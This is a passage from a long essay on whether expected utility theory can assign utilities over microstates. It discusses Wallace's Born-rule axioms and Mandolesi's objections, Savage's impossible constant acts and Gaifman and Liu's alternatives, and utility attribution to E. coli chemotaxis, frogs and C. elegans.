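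None of this matters much when there are only a handful of outcomes. Ten comparisons fix an outcome's utility to within 0.001, and if one uses the midpoint of each interval, the error bound in the last section guarantees the ranking of any two lotteries whose calculated values differ by more than 0.001. DRMacIver grants that people come to behave roughly like utility maximizers in small domains they understand well. But there are too many microstates for this procedure. Before asking about any probabilities, one has to find the best and worst outcomes, which means considering every outcome at least once. A gram of water has e^(2.8×10²³) microstates, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

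### Systems small enough to control

Physicists can come close to offering a lottery over microstates if the system is small enough. They hold single ions (charged atoms) in place with electric fields and use them as qubits, which are systems with two perfectly distinguishable states. To put an ion in a chosen state, they shine a laser on it that excites it out of every other state. The ion eventually falls into the one state that the laser doesn't affect and stays there, while the light it has scattered carries the entropy away. They read out the result with another laser, which makes the ion glow in one of its two states but not the other. The error in each step can be well below one per cent.

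A further pulse can turn the chosen state into a superposition in which the ion will glow with probability 0.7 and stay dark with probability 0.3, which is very nearly a lottery over two microstates of the ion. Ten qubits have 1,024 distinguishable states, and a ten-bit name can pick out any of them. But errors accumulate as the system grows. If each qubit ends up in the right state with probability 0.999, all the qubits do so with probability 0.99 in a system of ten, 0.37 in a system of a thousand, and less than 0.0001 in a system of ten thousand. A gram of water has 3 × 10²² molecules. The limits on naming, preparing and reading out a microstate therefore apply to large systems and don't rule out every lottery over microstates.

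### Wallace's axioms about available acts

Decision theorists usually assume that the lotteries they need exist. In *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009), the philosopher of physics David Wallace treats every act as a physical process, so he needs axioms stating which processes an agent can carry out.

Wallace works within the Everett or "many-worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which a measurement splits the universe into branches. Every possible result occurs in some branch, and each branch contains a version of the observer. Each branch also has a weight, which is the squared size of a number called its amplitude. The Born rule states that the weight of a result is its probability, but if every result occurs, it is unclear what a probability could be. Wallace developed an argument by the physicist David Deutsch and set out to prove that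 a rational agent must treat the weights as if they were probabilities.

The agent in Wallace's theory knows the exact quantum state of its branch. Wallace calls this assumption unrealistic but convenient, since knowing the weights would be enough in practice. The agent's preferences ignore most of that detail. Wallace groups quantum states, which are his microstates, into macrostates, and macrostates into rewards. Decoherence largely determines the macrostates. In this process, contact with the surroundings stops the parts of a superposition from interfering with each other, so that they behave as separate branches. The agent has no preference between macrostates in the same reward, just as, in Wallace's example, someone offered a million dollars doesn't care about the colour of the cheque.

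These categories must also obey ordinary logic, which arbitrary quantum states don't. The mathematician André Mandolesi (2018) explains in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics II* that one decision problem can't include both "the spin points up" and "the spin points right" as events, because neither includes or excludes the other. It can include "an instrument tested for up and found it" and "an instrument tested for right", provided the instruments end up in sufficiently different states. Bets in this theory therefore pay out according to what instruments record.

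The proof starts with two games. In game A, an apparatus measures a spin whose up and down results have equal weight, and the agent gets a reward if the result is up. In game B, it gets the same reward if the result is down. Both games end with one branch that has the reward and one that doesn't, but the records in those branches differ between the games. By Wallace's Erasure axiom, for any two states with the same reward, the agent has an act available in each that leads to the same quantum state. For example, it might keep the prize and throw away the apparatus without noting the result. After suitable erasures, A and B leave the world in the same state. By the State Supervenience axiom, preferences depend only on the state an act produces, so the agent must be indifferent between the two games with erasure. By Branching Indifference, its future selves don't care whether they erase, since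 their rewards stay the same, and by Diachronic Consistency it must agree with them now. It is therefore indifferent between A and B.

Unequal weights require Branching Availability, the condition that for any list of positive weights that add up to 1, the agent can perform an act whose results have those weights. Suppose game C pays on a result with weight 2/3, while game D has three results with weight 1/3 each and pays on two of them. After winning C, the agent can make another measurement with two equally weighted results, neither of which affects the reward. C then has two winning branches and one losing branch, each with weight 1/3, as D does, so the agent must be indifferent between C and D. Arguments of this kind establish that only the total weight of each reward matters.

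The rest follows von Neumann and Morgenstern's calibration, with weights in place of probabilities. Reward Availability guarantees that some act gives the agent a particular reward in every branch, which is the equivalent of a prize for certain. To ensure that some weight makes the agent indifferent, Wallace has to exclude rewards that are infinitely better than others, or better by only an infinitesimal amount. He does so with two continuity axioms. Under Problem Continuity, every act close enough to an available act is available too. Under Solution Continuity, slight changes to two acts don't reverse a strict preference between them. The agent then ranks each act a by

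EU(a) = Σ wₐ(r) u(r),

summing over rewards r, where wₐ(r) is the total weight that a gives to r. Utility attaches to rewards, and a microstate has a utility only because it belongs to one.

Wallace defends Reward Availability by observing that one can always hand people envelopes of cash, and Branching Availability by observing that physicists can prepare quantum systems in arbitrary states. The second claim is roughly true of small systems such as the trapped ion, and Branching Availability needs only a small system. The odds in his lotteries can be finely adjusted because they come from a system small enough to control, while the prizes are coarse, so nobody has to prepare them in a chosen microstate. He defends both continuity axioms by arguing that no physical agent can distinguish acts with unlimited precision, or act on a preference that depends on such distinctions. DRMacIver counts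 the same limit against utility theory. Wallace answers a sceptic who asks why a rational strategy should have to be physically possible by saying that one might as well advise traders always to buy shares that are about to rise.

Wallace's axiom of Microstate Indifference states that an agent doesn't care which microstate it is in within a given macrostate. He uses it to rank rewards. "The agent prefers a meal to nothing" compares two enormous sets of microstates, and it has a clear meaning only if it makes no difference which member of each set the agent gets. Wallace defends the axiom both as true by definition, since the macrostates are too coarse if an agent does care, and on the grounds that an agent has no practical control over which microstate of a macrostate it gets. These defences match the two ways in which a coarse outcome can meet the stability condition, but they aren't interchangeable,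 because an agent that lacks control may still have a preference it can't act on.

### Mandolesi's objections

The first of Mandolesi's two papers, *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2017), checks the proof formally and finds it mostly correct, apart from some missing conditions and errors that seem repairable. It also finds that the formal version of Microstate Indifference doesn't match Wallace's defence of it. The formal version covers acts that start in different macrostates, and it refers to rewards, which the informal version never mentions. The mismatch doesn't damage the proof, because Mandolesi derives the ranking of rewards from the other axioms. But these include Branching Indifference, whose formal version makes an agent indifferent to any act that leaves it in the same reward, whether or not the act causes branching. The proof therefore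 still assumes indifference to microscopic detail, as part of Branching Indifference.

In the second paper, on the concepts and the axioms, Mandolesi lists 17 problems, one of which is that Wallace never properly defines a macrostate. Wallace calls the fineness of his macrostates "underspecified", and his formal definition allows a macrostate to be as small as a single quantum state or as large as the space of all of them. Mandolesi also finds it unclear whether a macrostate describes only the agent and the apparatus or also every trace of the past in their surroundings.

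The vagueness about the size of macrostates matters less than it seems to. If someone splits a macrostate into smaller ones, their weights add up to the weight of the original, so the total weight of each reward stays the same. But splitting does change the number of branches. Suppose an act has two equally weighted branches, one with a reward of utility r and the other with utility 0. An agent that counts branches values the act at r/2, as does an agent that uses weights. If a second measurement splits the rewarded branch in two, the agent that counts branches values the act at 2r/3, although it gets nothing more, while the agent that uses weights still values it at r/2.

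The ambiguity of "reward" is more serious. Wallace defines a reward as a class of states between which the agent has no preference, but when he writes about envelopes of cash, he treats it as a tangible prize. Mandolesi argues that the defence of the axioms depends on switching between these meanings. An extra measurement leaves the cash in the envelope, but it moves an agent who dislikes branching to a different class of states, which by that definition is a different reward. It would be circular to reply that the agent stays in the same class because it doesn't care about branching.

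Wallace has a separate reason for this indifference. In *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood* (2007), he conceded that erasing a record will itself usually cause branching, but argued that branching happens all the time anyway. In the later paper he adds that nobody can control branching, so nobody could act on a preference about it. Mandolesi replies that an agent might still value some measure of branches that nobody has thought of yet.

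A modeler can avoid the circle by choosing the categories first, say "meal" and "no meal", and treating indifference within them as a hypothesis that the agent's choices may refute. The experimenters who measured the macaques' utilities did this by using volumes of juice as their categories. The axioms then describe only some agents, which is enough to give those agents a utility function but not enough for Wallace, who wants to show that rationality permits no alternative.

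Because rewards are subspaces of the space of quantum states, Wallace also has to assume that an agent who is indifferent between two states is equally indifferent to a superposition of them. The philosopher Adam Elga suggested a case that challenges this assumption. A student prefers physics to history, but would most like one future self to study each. Wallace replies, as defenders of Allais's subjects do, that if the student really has this preference, studying history after such a split is a different reward from studying history without a split. He admits that decision theory would be unworkable if every outcome's utility depended so closely on how it came about.

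Mandolesi also doubts that anyone can perform the acts the axioms describe. Reward Availability requires an act whose branches all lie within one reward, but quantum states spread, and any imprecision puts a small component outside that reward. In his example, an agent gets $1,000 if a spin points up and pays $1,000,000 if it points down. A spin prepared to point exactly up would guarantee the $1,000, but the slightest error creates a branch in which the agent pays. Someone who accepts the Born rule can ignore this branch, because a weight of one in a billion lowers the bet's expected value by only a tenth of a cent. The agent in Wallace's proof can't ignore it, since it has no reason to discount small weights until the proof is complete. The objection therefore counts against Wallace's attempt to derive probabilities from the Everett interpretation, but it doesn't affect someone who takes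 the probabilities from experiments and asks only which lotteries are physically possible.

Erasure is a problem because it requires two acts whose results agree in every microscopic detail. Mandolesi objects that the agent would have to remove all traces of the game from its environment, but Wallace relies on those traces when he assumes that branches never merge again. Unitarity also prevents any single act from turning two distinguishable states into one. Wallace's axiom avoids contradicting unitarity by using a different act for each state, but an agent could pick the right pair only with the microscopic control that he says agents lack. He answers that an agent can't tell which erasure it is performing, so if any erasure is available, all of them should count as available. Mandolesi replies that acts which start in different macrostates must end in detectably different states, so there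 is no reason to treat them all as indistinguishable.

One could instead assume that an agent is indifferent between two acts if they give the same weights to the same rewards, and then nobody would have to erase anything. According to Mallah, in *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008, later revised), Wallace assumed this in a 2005 version of his argument, calling it Equivalence, and critics disputed it. The 2009 proof derives Equivalence, but Mallah objects that Wallace has still shown only that his assumptions imply the Born rule, and that the real question is whether to grant them. Equivalence is a modest assumption for someone who already treats the weights as probabilities. Mandolesi observes that it is the quantum counterpart of the usual practice of describing a lottery only by its prizes and their probabilities.

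## Preferences about acts that no one could perform

Limits on preparing and detecting microstates restrict the lotteries that anyone can offer. But the axioms of expected utility theory concern preferences, and people have preferences about many things that nobody will ever offer them. Edouard Harris made this reply in the comments on johnswentworth's post. He granted that most agents can't bet directly on every outcome in their model of the world, but said a modeler can still treat them as if they were betting on lotteries over those outcomes. He thought this was a fine way to justify using expected utility.

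Wentworth gave two answers. The first is that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes a lottery's probabilities as given, so the modeler needs an outside reason to choose them, and the chosen probabilities may still differ from the agent's own. Harris tried to derive them from ignorance alone, by treating outcomes as equally likely when nothing the modeler knows distinguishes them. He saw that this needs outside justification too, because the axioms don't determine which outcomes are interchangeable. Physics provides it for a gram of water, since physicists routinely give equal probability to all the microstates that fit the water's large-scale properties. But an animal's expectations about the water may be quite different.

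Wentworth's second answer is that a claim about an agent's beliefs and utilities should be able to turn out false. He wanted to know in what sense a bacterium approximately maximizes expected utility and a rock doesn't. A modeler who may choose any utility function over microstates can make the rock an expected utility maximizer too, by assigning utility 1 to whatever microstates the rock ends up in and 0 to all others.

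His example of probabilities that do have content comes from finance. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price on a certain date. Suppose the share will be worth $90, $100 or $110 on that date, and ignore interest. An option to buy at $100 pays $10 if the share reaches $110 and nothing otherwise, so if it costs $3, the implied probability of $110 is 0.3. An option to buy at $90 pays $10 if the share is worth $100 and $20 if it is worth $110. If this option costs $11, then

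10 × P($100) + 20 × 0.3 = 11,

which makes the probability of $100 equal to 0.5 and leaves 0.2 for $90. The share itself must now cost 0.2 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 110 = $101, and at any other price no set of probabilities would fit. Nor would any fit if the first option cost $6, because the probability of $100 would have to be −0.1.

According to Wentworth, many theorems about agents work in the same way, but use the trade-offs an agent accepts instead of market prices. Harris added that option prices are informative because traders profit from pricing options more accurately, and because markets have repeatedly favoured those who earned higher returns. If an agent has never faced a trade-off between two microstates, the method has no evidence from which to infer a preference between them.

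### The acts Savage needed

Savage's theory avoids Wentworth's first complaint by deriving probabilities from preferences, but it requires preferences about a great many imaginary acts. Savage explained preference in terms of choice, so that, loosely, someone prefers f to g if he would choose f when he had to decide between them and had no other options. He thought it very important that decisions could settle such questions, at least in principle, and objected to settling them by introspection. Most of these decisions never arise, but there can still be a fact about what someone would choose if he had to. The problem is that some of the acts are impossible.

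A constant act has the same consequence in every state of the world. Savage used constant acts to turn a ranking of acts into a ranking of consequences. One consequence ranks above another if the constant act that yields the first ranks above the constant act that yields the second. His proof requires a constant act for every consequence. Gaifman and Liu call this requirement the constant act assumption and point out that Savage never states it explicitly.

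The stronger rectangular field assumption holds that the agent ranks every function from states to consequences, whether or not anyone could carry it out. Baccelli (2021) sets up Savage's theory this way in *Expected Utility in 3D*. In *Context-Dependent Utilities*, Gaifman and Liu (2015) observe that Savage sometimes counts every such function as an act, although his proof does not need all of them.

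Their example of a traveller who may go by plane or by train shows how quickly impossible acts appear. With three states and four consequences, her problem might look like this:

| Act | Flight on time | Flight late | Flight cancelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the airport | arrives by plane at noon | arrives by plane at night | stuck at the airport |
| Take the train | arrives by train | arrives by train | arrives by train |

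There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 functions from these states to these consequences. One of them leaves her stuck at the airport if the flight is on time or late, and has her arrive by plane at noon if the flight is cancelled. The constant act "arrive by plane at noon" is another, and it also has her arrive on a cancelled flight. Only two of the four consequences can occur in each state, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 functions are free of such contradictions. Of the four constant acts, only taking the train is possible.

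An example from Savage shows that describing the consequences more broadly doesn't solve the problem. Someone going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but doesn't know whether the picnic will be near water. She could own either in any state. But a bathing suit is worth more near water, so learning the state could reverse her preference between the two, and Savage's third postulate rules out such reversals between consequences. He therefore treated buying the suit as an act, and took the consequences to be experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on the beach with a new racket while they swim. Gaifman and Liu object that the constant act for the swim then requires her to enjoy the swim while she sits on the beach with her racket.

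The theory thus has two conflicting requirements. For a consequence to have the same value in every state, its description must include whatever affects its value. But the more the description includes, the fewer the states in which the consequence can occur. Replacing each consequence with an equally good sum of money would resolve the conflict, because people can win $10 in any weather. Gaifman and Liu reject this because the theory's great attraction is that it can be used to evaluate things other than money and goods.

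Without the impossible acts, Savage's proof can no longer compare consequences that never occur in the same state, or measure how much better one is than another. If the traveller prefers the airport to the train, this shows only that

P(on time) u(noon) + P(late) u(night) + P(cancelled) u(stuck) > u(train).

Suppose the utilities are 1 for noon, 0.5 for the train, 0.4 for night and 0 for being stuck. The left-hand side is 0.84 if the three states have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and 0.58 if they have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Both sets of probabilities fit her choice, and so do many other utilities.

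The mathematician Ethan Bolker objected that nobody should be asked to rank things they think cannot occur. His own theory assigns utilities to propositions and needs no constant acts. In Savage's defense, he wanted the axioms mainly to check his own decisions for consistency, though he allowed that they might also roughly predict how people or animals behave. An imaginary act can be a useful test of consistency, as the imaginary tickets in Allais's problem were for him.

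Gaifman and Liu accept imaginary tickets, since every decision theory uses hypothetical cases, but they object to acts such as making a good six-egg omelet from five good eggs and a rotten one. Although the cook can imagine this act, he must also take it seriously enough to rank it alongside everyday possibilities. If he has no idea how to do that, we can't learn much from his answers about whether his other preferences are consistent.

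### What a complete ranking leaves open

Even an agent who ranked all 64 acts would not reveal its probabilities. Baccelli shows this with one line of algebra. Let P be the probability that Savage's theorem yields, and let Q be any other probability that gives every state a positive chance. Then

Σ P(s) u(f(s)) = Σ Q(s) × [P(s)/Q(s)] u(f(s)).

The right-hand side is also an expected utility, calculated with Q and a utility function that varies from state to state. It ranks all acts in the same order as the left-hand side. For example, the farmer's bets on firewood fit a probability of either 0.5 or 0.75 for a cold winter. One could even describe all agents who obey Savage's axioms as having the same beliefs and differing only in their utilities. Savage's theorem selects P by assuming that utilities don't vary with the state, and no choice between acts can test that assumption.

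Baccelli names people who stressed this point earlier, including the economist Jacques Drèze in 1961, and Savage himself with the game theorist Robert Aumann. Drèze later printed the *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987) as an appendix to his work on state-dependent preferences.

*State-Dependent Utilities* traces the ambiguity to the choice of which acts to treat as constant. In its example, a euro will be worth either one dollar or two, and an agent values a dollar paid in the first case as much as a dollar paid in the second. If dollars have a constant value, the agent must think the two cases equally likely. If euros have a constant value, the agent must think the second case twice as likely, because a dollar is worth one euro in the first case and half a euro in the second. The paper explains Savage's small-world problem in the same way. The observer who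 inferred a probability of 0.75 from the farmer's bets had treated firewood as a prize of constant value.

Here, choices reveal more about an agent's utilities than about its probabilities. Baccelli notes that within any state to which P gives a positive probability, all these descriptions agree on the ratios between differences in utility. The exception is a state in which the agent's choices never depend on what it would get. The agent would make the same choices whether it thought that state impossible or thought it possible but didn't care what happened there. An animal that ignores some arrangement of particles when it chooses could be in either position.

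The known remedies add more hypothetical preferences. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) supplements the ranking of acts with a ranking of lotteries in which chance determines both the state and the prize. The farmer might have to consider a coin toss that brings either a cold winter with firewood or a mild winter without it. *State-Dependent Utilities* also introduces a new kind of hypothetical act. The remedies recover a probability, but a coin toss cannot determine the weather. If the aim was to infer beliefs from choices the farmer might actually face, these methods move further from it.

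### Two constant acts instead of one for every consequence

Gaifman and Liu found a way to do without most of the constant acts. They assume only that there are two, and that the agent isn't indifferent between them. Taking the train is the only possible constant act in the traveller's table, but staying at home can be the second because she can do that whatever happens to the flight.

Set the utility of staying at home at 0 and that of arriving by train at 1. The proof first derives probabilities from bets in which she takes the train if some event occurs and otherwise stays at home. It then assigns a utility to each "feasible" consequence, meaning one that some act brings about in an event of positive probability. Suppose the flight has a 0.2 chance of being late. Compare two acts:

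- She arrives by plane at night if the flight is late, and otherwise stays at home.
- She takes the train with probability r, and otherwise stays at home.

If she is indifferent when r is 0.1, then

0.2 × u(night) = 0.1 × 1,

so arriving by plane at night has a utility of 0.5. This never requires her to imagine arriving at night on a flight that landed at noon. She could perform either act, provided the airline announces the delay before she leaves home and she has a spinner to fix r.

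Their theorem then guarantees that expected utility determines her preferences among all acts with finitely many consequences, but it doesn't cover acts with infinitely many. Savage had considered such a restriction and rejected it, although he saw that it would exclude little of practical importance. Even the length of a human life has only finitely many possible values when rounded to the nearest microsecond. But he thought the same argument would rule out infinite sets in applied mathematics, where they are very useful. Gaifman and Liu reply that his theory was meant as a philosophical foundation for probability, and that convenience is a poor reason to build impossible acts into a foundation.

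Gaifman and Liu also reduce the number of events the agent must compare. To derive probabilities, Savage divided an event into two nearly equal parts and a small remainder, then repeatedly shrank the remainder. Eliminating it took infinitely many steps, which required at least as many events as there are real numbers. Gaifman and Liu instead keep the remainders and divide them further, until all of them together are too small to affect the comparisons the proof needs. A countable collection of events is then enough to fix a unique probability. There may be no event with a probability of exactly one half, but there are events with probabilities as close to it as one likes, which is enough to measure utilities.

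Some imaginary acts remain, because Gaifman and Liu keep Savage's assumption that one can cut and paste acts, following one act in some states and another in the rest. Cutting and pasting the traveller's two original acts yields exactly the eight functions that contain no contradictions. Several of these require her to know about the flight in advance. The cook's acts likewise include breaking the sixth egg into the bowl only if it is good, which he couldn't do unless he already knew its condition. In such cases the agent lacks information, but the act still assigns each state a consequence that could occur in it.

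A further difficulty is that a feasible consequence may not have the same value wherever it occurs. Arriving by plane at night might be worth 0.6 to the traveller if fog caused the delay and 0.4 if a strike did. Savage's third postulate rules out such differences by means of constant acts, so it says nothing about a consequence that has no constant act. In their earlier paper, Gaifman and Liu allow the differences and make utility depend on the event as well as on the consequence:

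U(f) = Σ P(Eᵢ) u(Eᵢ, xᵢ),

where Eᵢ is the event in which act f leads to consequence xᵢ. If fog and strikes are equally likely, arriving at night has a utility of 0.5 across both causes of delay. This is an average over details, as the value of "I eat mushrooms" was. With utilities of this kind, the picnicker could count owning a racket as a consequence after all, with one utility near water and another near a tennis court.

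Such utilities predict less, because we can't infer what a late arrival is worth in a strike from what it is worth in fog. The method also relies more on the two constant acts, because it assumes that the train is better than staying at home by the same amount in every state. If the agent values the train more in fog, the theorem will yield too high a probability of fog, for the same reason that the farmer's bets overstated the probability of a cold winter.

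### Dispositions and attitudes

Whether anyone can have preferences about impossible acts depends on what preferences are. On a behavioural reading, they are dispositions to choose. A disposition can exist without ever being exercised. A sugar lump is soluble even if it never gets wet, and someone may prefer Rome to Paris without ever having to pick between them. But a traveller could not choose to arrive on a cancelled flight in any possible circumstances, so she has no disposition to choose or refuse it. If a swindler convinced her that he sold tickets for such flights, her choice would show only what she prefers when she believes him.

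On a mentalist reading, preferences are attitudes that lead to choices but can exist without them. People wish that a dead friend were alive, or that they had been born in another century, and they can often say which they would like more. Bolker's objection has less force here, because people can want something they believe is impossible. But the mentalist still has to show that the traveller has an attitude to each of the 64 functions, and that these attitudes are precise and consistent enough to satisfy the axioms. Savage also could not easily use this defence, because he didn't want to rely on introspection to settle what anyone prefers.

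Gaifman and Liu's account of the cook fits the mentalist reading better. The cook works out his preference from how likely he thinks the egg is to be good and how much he minds washing a saucer, rather than consulting a ready-made ranking of acts. If his beliefs and values come first, he can have them without ranking acts that no one could perform, and the theorem describes one way a sufficiently rich set of preferences would reveal them. This is little help to anyone who agrees with Baccelli that the theorem's main purpose is to give probabilities a basis in behaviour.

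A modeler can use impossible acts without settling the dispute by claiming only that the agent's preferences among possible acts could be extended to rank all 64 acts in a way that satisfies the axioms. This claim can be false, as Wentworth's second answer requires. For example, no such extension exists if the traveller prefers the airport to the train, the train to staying at home, and staying at home to the airport. When the claim is true, there are usually many extensions with different utilities, and nothing about the agent singles out one of them.

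On the behavioural reading, nobody has preferences between individual microstates of a gram of water, because nobody could name, produce or detect them. If a utility function gives them equal values, that is a modeler's convention and doesn't show that the agent is indifferent. Savage suggested testing for indifference by adding a small bonus to one option and seeing whether the agent then chooses it, but nobody could offer these microstates as options. By contrast, an experimenter can offer bets on whether a single trapped ion will glow, and someone who cared which state it was in could choose accordingly.

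The mentalist reading allows an agent to care about microstates that it can't control, provided it has some way to think about them. No person could keep in mind the name of a single microstate, which would be 4 × 10²³ bits long, so people can only have attitudes to classes of microstates that they can describe, such as those in which a patient is free of pain. An animal with no idea of particles has attitudes to food and warmth, and these give microstates utilities only if a coarse-graining connects microstates to food and warmth. On either reading, Harris's modeler can write down a lottery over microstates and take its probabilities from physics. But any variation in utility within a category that the agent can't divide, even in thought, comes from the modeler.

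## Attributing utilities to bacteria, worms and machines

The trick of assigning utility 1 to whatever a rock does, and 0 to everything else, works for any system. Let a history be the complete sequence of what a system receives and does, and let π be the rule that gives the system's next action after each partial history. Define

u(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one that π gives, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

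Following π then has an expected utility of 1 whatever the probabilities of the inputs are, and no other rule can do better.

The construction also fits behaviour that most people would call irrational. Suppose someone pays a dollar to swap an apple for a pear, a dollar to swap the pear for a fig, and a dollar to swap the fig for the apple. If the outcomes are pieces of fruit and sums of money, no utility function fits, because she would have to value each fruit above itself. If the outcomes are histories, "has the apple and never traded" and "has the apple after three swaps" are different outcomes, and she may prefer the second. Attributing a utility function is therefore informative only if the modeler restricts the outcomes enough to rule out some possible behaviour. The modeler must also assume that some outcomes are better than others, since a function that gives every outcome the same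 utility fits any behaviour.

*E. coli*, the bacterium in Wentworth's question, can turn out to differ from a rock only under such restrictions. In the comments on his post, Wentworth gave Pareto optimality as an example of a condition that some behaviour would fail. An agent's choices are Pareto optimal if no other available choices would give it more of one thing it wants without giving it less of another. Suppose a bacterium gives up two units of one nutrient, serine, for one unit of another, aspartate, and later gives up one unit of aspartate for one of serine. It has lost a unit of serine and gained nothing, so its choices don't maximize any utility function that increases with its total of each. But applying the condition requires already knowing that the bacterium wants serine and aspartate.

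### What *E. coli* swims towards

*E. coli* swims in nearly straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that leave it pointing in a new direction. *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* explains that a bacterium is too small to compare chemical concentrations at its two ends while it swims, so it compares them over time. The cell is about two micrometres long and covers at least ten times that distance in a second, so the concentration around it changes much more over a second of swimming than it varies along the cell's length.

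*Response of Escherichia coli chemotaxis pathway to pyrimidine deoxyribonucleosides* describes the steps. When receptors in the cell's membrane bind an attractant, a protein called CheA becomes less active and attaches fewer phosphate groups to another protein, CheY. CheY causes tumbles only when it carries a phosphate group, so the cell tumbles less and keeps going. Meanwhile, two enzymes add methyl groups to the receptors or remove them, which gradually cancels the effect of a steady concentration. The methyl groups serve as a short memory of how many receptors were occupied a few seconds ago, so CheA's activity depends on the change since then. A cell that happens to swim up a gradient has longer runs than one that swims down it, and on average the cells drift upwards.

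A utility function for this cell could increase with at least three quantities: the occupancy of its receptors, the concentration of nutrients around it, or its growth. In nature, the three usually rise together. According to *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology*, the strongest attractants in a class of chemicals tend to be the ones that bacteria consume first. To tell the candidates apart, an experimenter needs unusual chemicals or bacteria for which the three quantities don't rise together.

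*A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* lists what the biologist Julius Adler found in 1969. Some chemicals attracted *E. coli* although it couldn't metabolize them, and others didn't attract it although it metabolized them extensively. Chemicals still attracted the bacteria when another food was already present. In *Escherichia coli Mutants Defective in Chemotaxis Toward Specific Chemicals*, Hazelbauer, Mesibov and Adler (1969) described a mutant that took up and oxidized serine normally but barely swam towards it.

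| Experiment | If utility is occupancy | If utility is nutrient concentration | If utility is growth | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical that binds a receptor but can't be metabolized | attracts | doesn't attract | doesn't attract | attracts |
| Nutrient that binds no receptor | doesn't attract | attracts | attracts | doesn't attract |
| Serine, for a mutant that metabolizes it but responds poorly to it | attracts weakly | attracts | attracts | attracts weakly |
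| Nutrient, for a cell that already has plenty of another | attracts | attracts | attracts weakly, if at all | attracts |

Occupancy predicts all four results. It also explains Adler's finding that chemicals with similar structures compete as attractants while unrelated ones do not, because similar molecules compete for the same receptors. A cell that sought only growth would treat any two equally good foods as substitutes, whatever their structures.

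The way an experimenter sets up the gradient can hide all this. The University of Utah's *An overview of E. coli chemotaxis* describes two methods. In one, the chemical diffuses out of a fine glass tube, and the experimenter counts the bacteria that swim in. In the other, the bacteria start in soft agar with the chemical spread evenly through it, and they create the gradient themselves by consuming it. A chemical they can't consume forms no gradient in the agar, so someone who used only agar might conclude that *E. coli* cares about nutrients.

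*E. coli* is attracted to 2-aminoisobutyrate, a chemical that resembles the amino acid alanine, even though it barely oxidizes it. Other bacteria behave differently. Poole, Smith and Armitage, in *Chemotactic signalling in Rhodobacter sphaeroides requires metabolism of attractants*, found that alanine attracted *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* but 2-aminoisobutyrate did not. The same transport system takes up both chemicals, but this species can metabolize only alanine. Structurally unrelated products of metabolism also weakened its response to alanine, as one would expect if the signal came from metabolism and not from a receptor for alanine. Something closer to growth is therefore the better candidate for what *Rhodobacter* prefers. Even *E. coli* may not rely on receptors alone, because *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, which compares the two mechanisms in a computer model, cites evidence that metabolism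 also influences its movements.

Adler's experiments identify which quantity the cell's movements depend on, but they don't determine a utility scale. For a single attractant, occupancy and concentration rise together, so ranking outcomes that are certain by either one gives the same order, but ranking gambles by their averages may not. Suppose a simple receptor is occupied a fraction c/(c + 10) of the time at a concentration of c micromoles per litre. A concentration of 10 gives an occupancy of 0.5. An even chance of 0 or 30 gives an average concentration of 15 but an average occupancy of only 0.375. An agent that maximized expected concentration would take the gamble, and one that maximized expected occupancy would refuse it. A swimming cell never faces this choice, because it can only respond to whatever it meets next.

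*E. coli* is also a poor maximizer over longer distances. Because its memory lasts only a few seconds, it will gather around a small source nearby even if a much richer one lies beyond plain water. Still, a utility function over occupancy gives testable predictions about what the cell will do around chemicals nobody has tried yet, whereas the function that makes a rock a maximizer predicts nothing until someone has found out what the rock does.

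### Flies, or small dark moving things

The experiments with indigestible attractants are still compatible with a utility function that includes nutrients, if we suppose the cell "believes" that occupied receptors mean nutrients are nearby. On that description, 2-aminoisobutyrate gives the cell a false belief, and the mutant wants serine as much as any other cell but can't tell where it is. Every prediction stays the same because the changes to the utility function and the beliefs cancel out.

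Philosophers have argued over a similar case for decades. Certain cells in a frog's eye fire when something small and dark moves across its field of view, and the frog snaps at it. In a pond the thing is usually a fly, but in a laboratory it may be a pellet. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if the signal is about flies, but not if the signal is about small dark moving things, even though it gets no fly.

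Ruth Millikan works out what a signal is about by looking at the systems that use it. The frog's signal helped its ancestors eat and survive only when the moving thing was food, so on her account the signal is about food. Karen Neander looks instead at the system that produces the signal. Natural selection shaped the frog's visual system to respond to small dark moving things, so on her account the signal is about those, even though the response persisted because such things were often nutritious. Applied to *E. coli*, Millikan's approach suggests that the signal is about nutrients and that the bacterium errs when it responds to the indigestible attractant, while Neander's suggests that the signal is about the chemicals the receptors evolved to detect.

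Fred Dretske's best-known example, published in 1986, is a bacterium. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, this leads them downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen is toxic to them. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. We can describe the internal magnets as misrepresenting where the oxygen-free water is, or as correctly indicating the direction of the local field. Dretske thought that nothing about such a simple organism requires the first description. He argued that an organism must be able to learn new cues for the same thing before its signals can clearly be about that thing. If the list of cues keeps changing while the thing they lead to stays the same, the signals can't be about the list.

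Dretske's condition suggests testing an organism's preferences by repeatedly exposing it to a cue that no longer leads to food and seeing whether it stops following the cue. If it does, it becomes awkward to describe its utility as a function of the cue alone. *E. coli*'s methyl groups adjust its sensitivity to an attractant, but they do not record whether the attractant turned out to be nutritious. A worm's nervous system can come closer to recording this.

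### A worm with a budget

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long that eats bacteria and has 302 neurons. "The nematode worm *C. elegans* chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility" (Katzen, Chung and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the worm's food choices are consistent by the standard economists apply to shoppers. The foods were *Comamonas* (the good food), on which worms grow quickly, and *Bacillus simplex* (the fair food), on which they grow somewhat more slowly.

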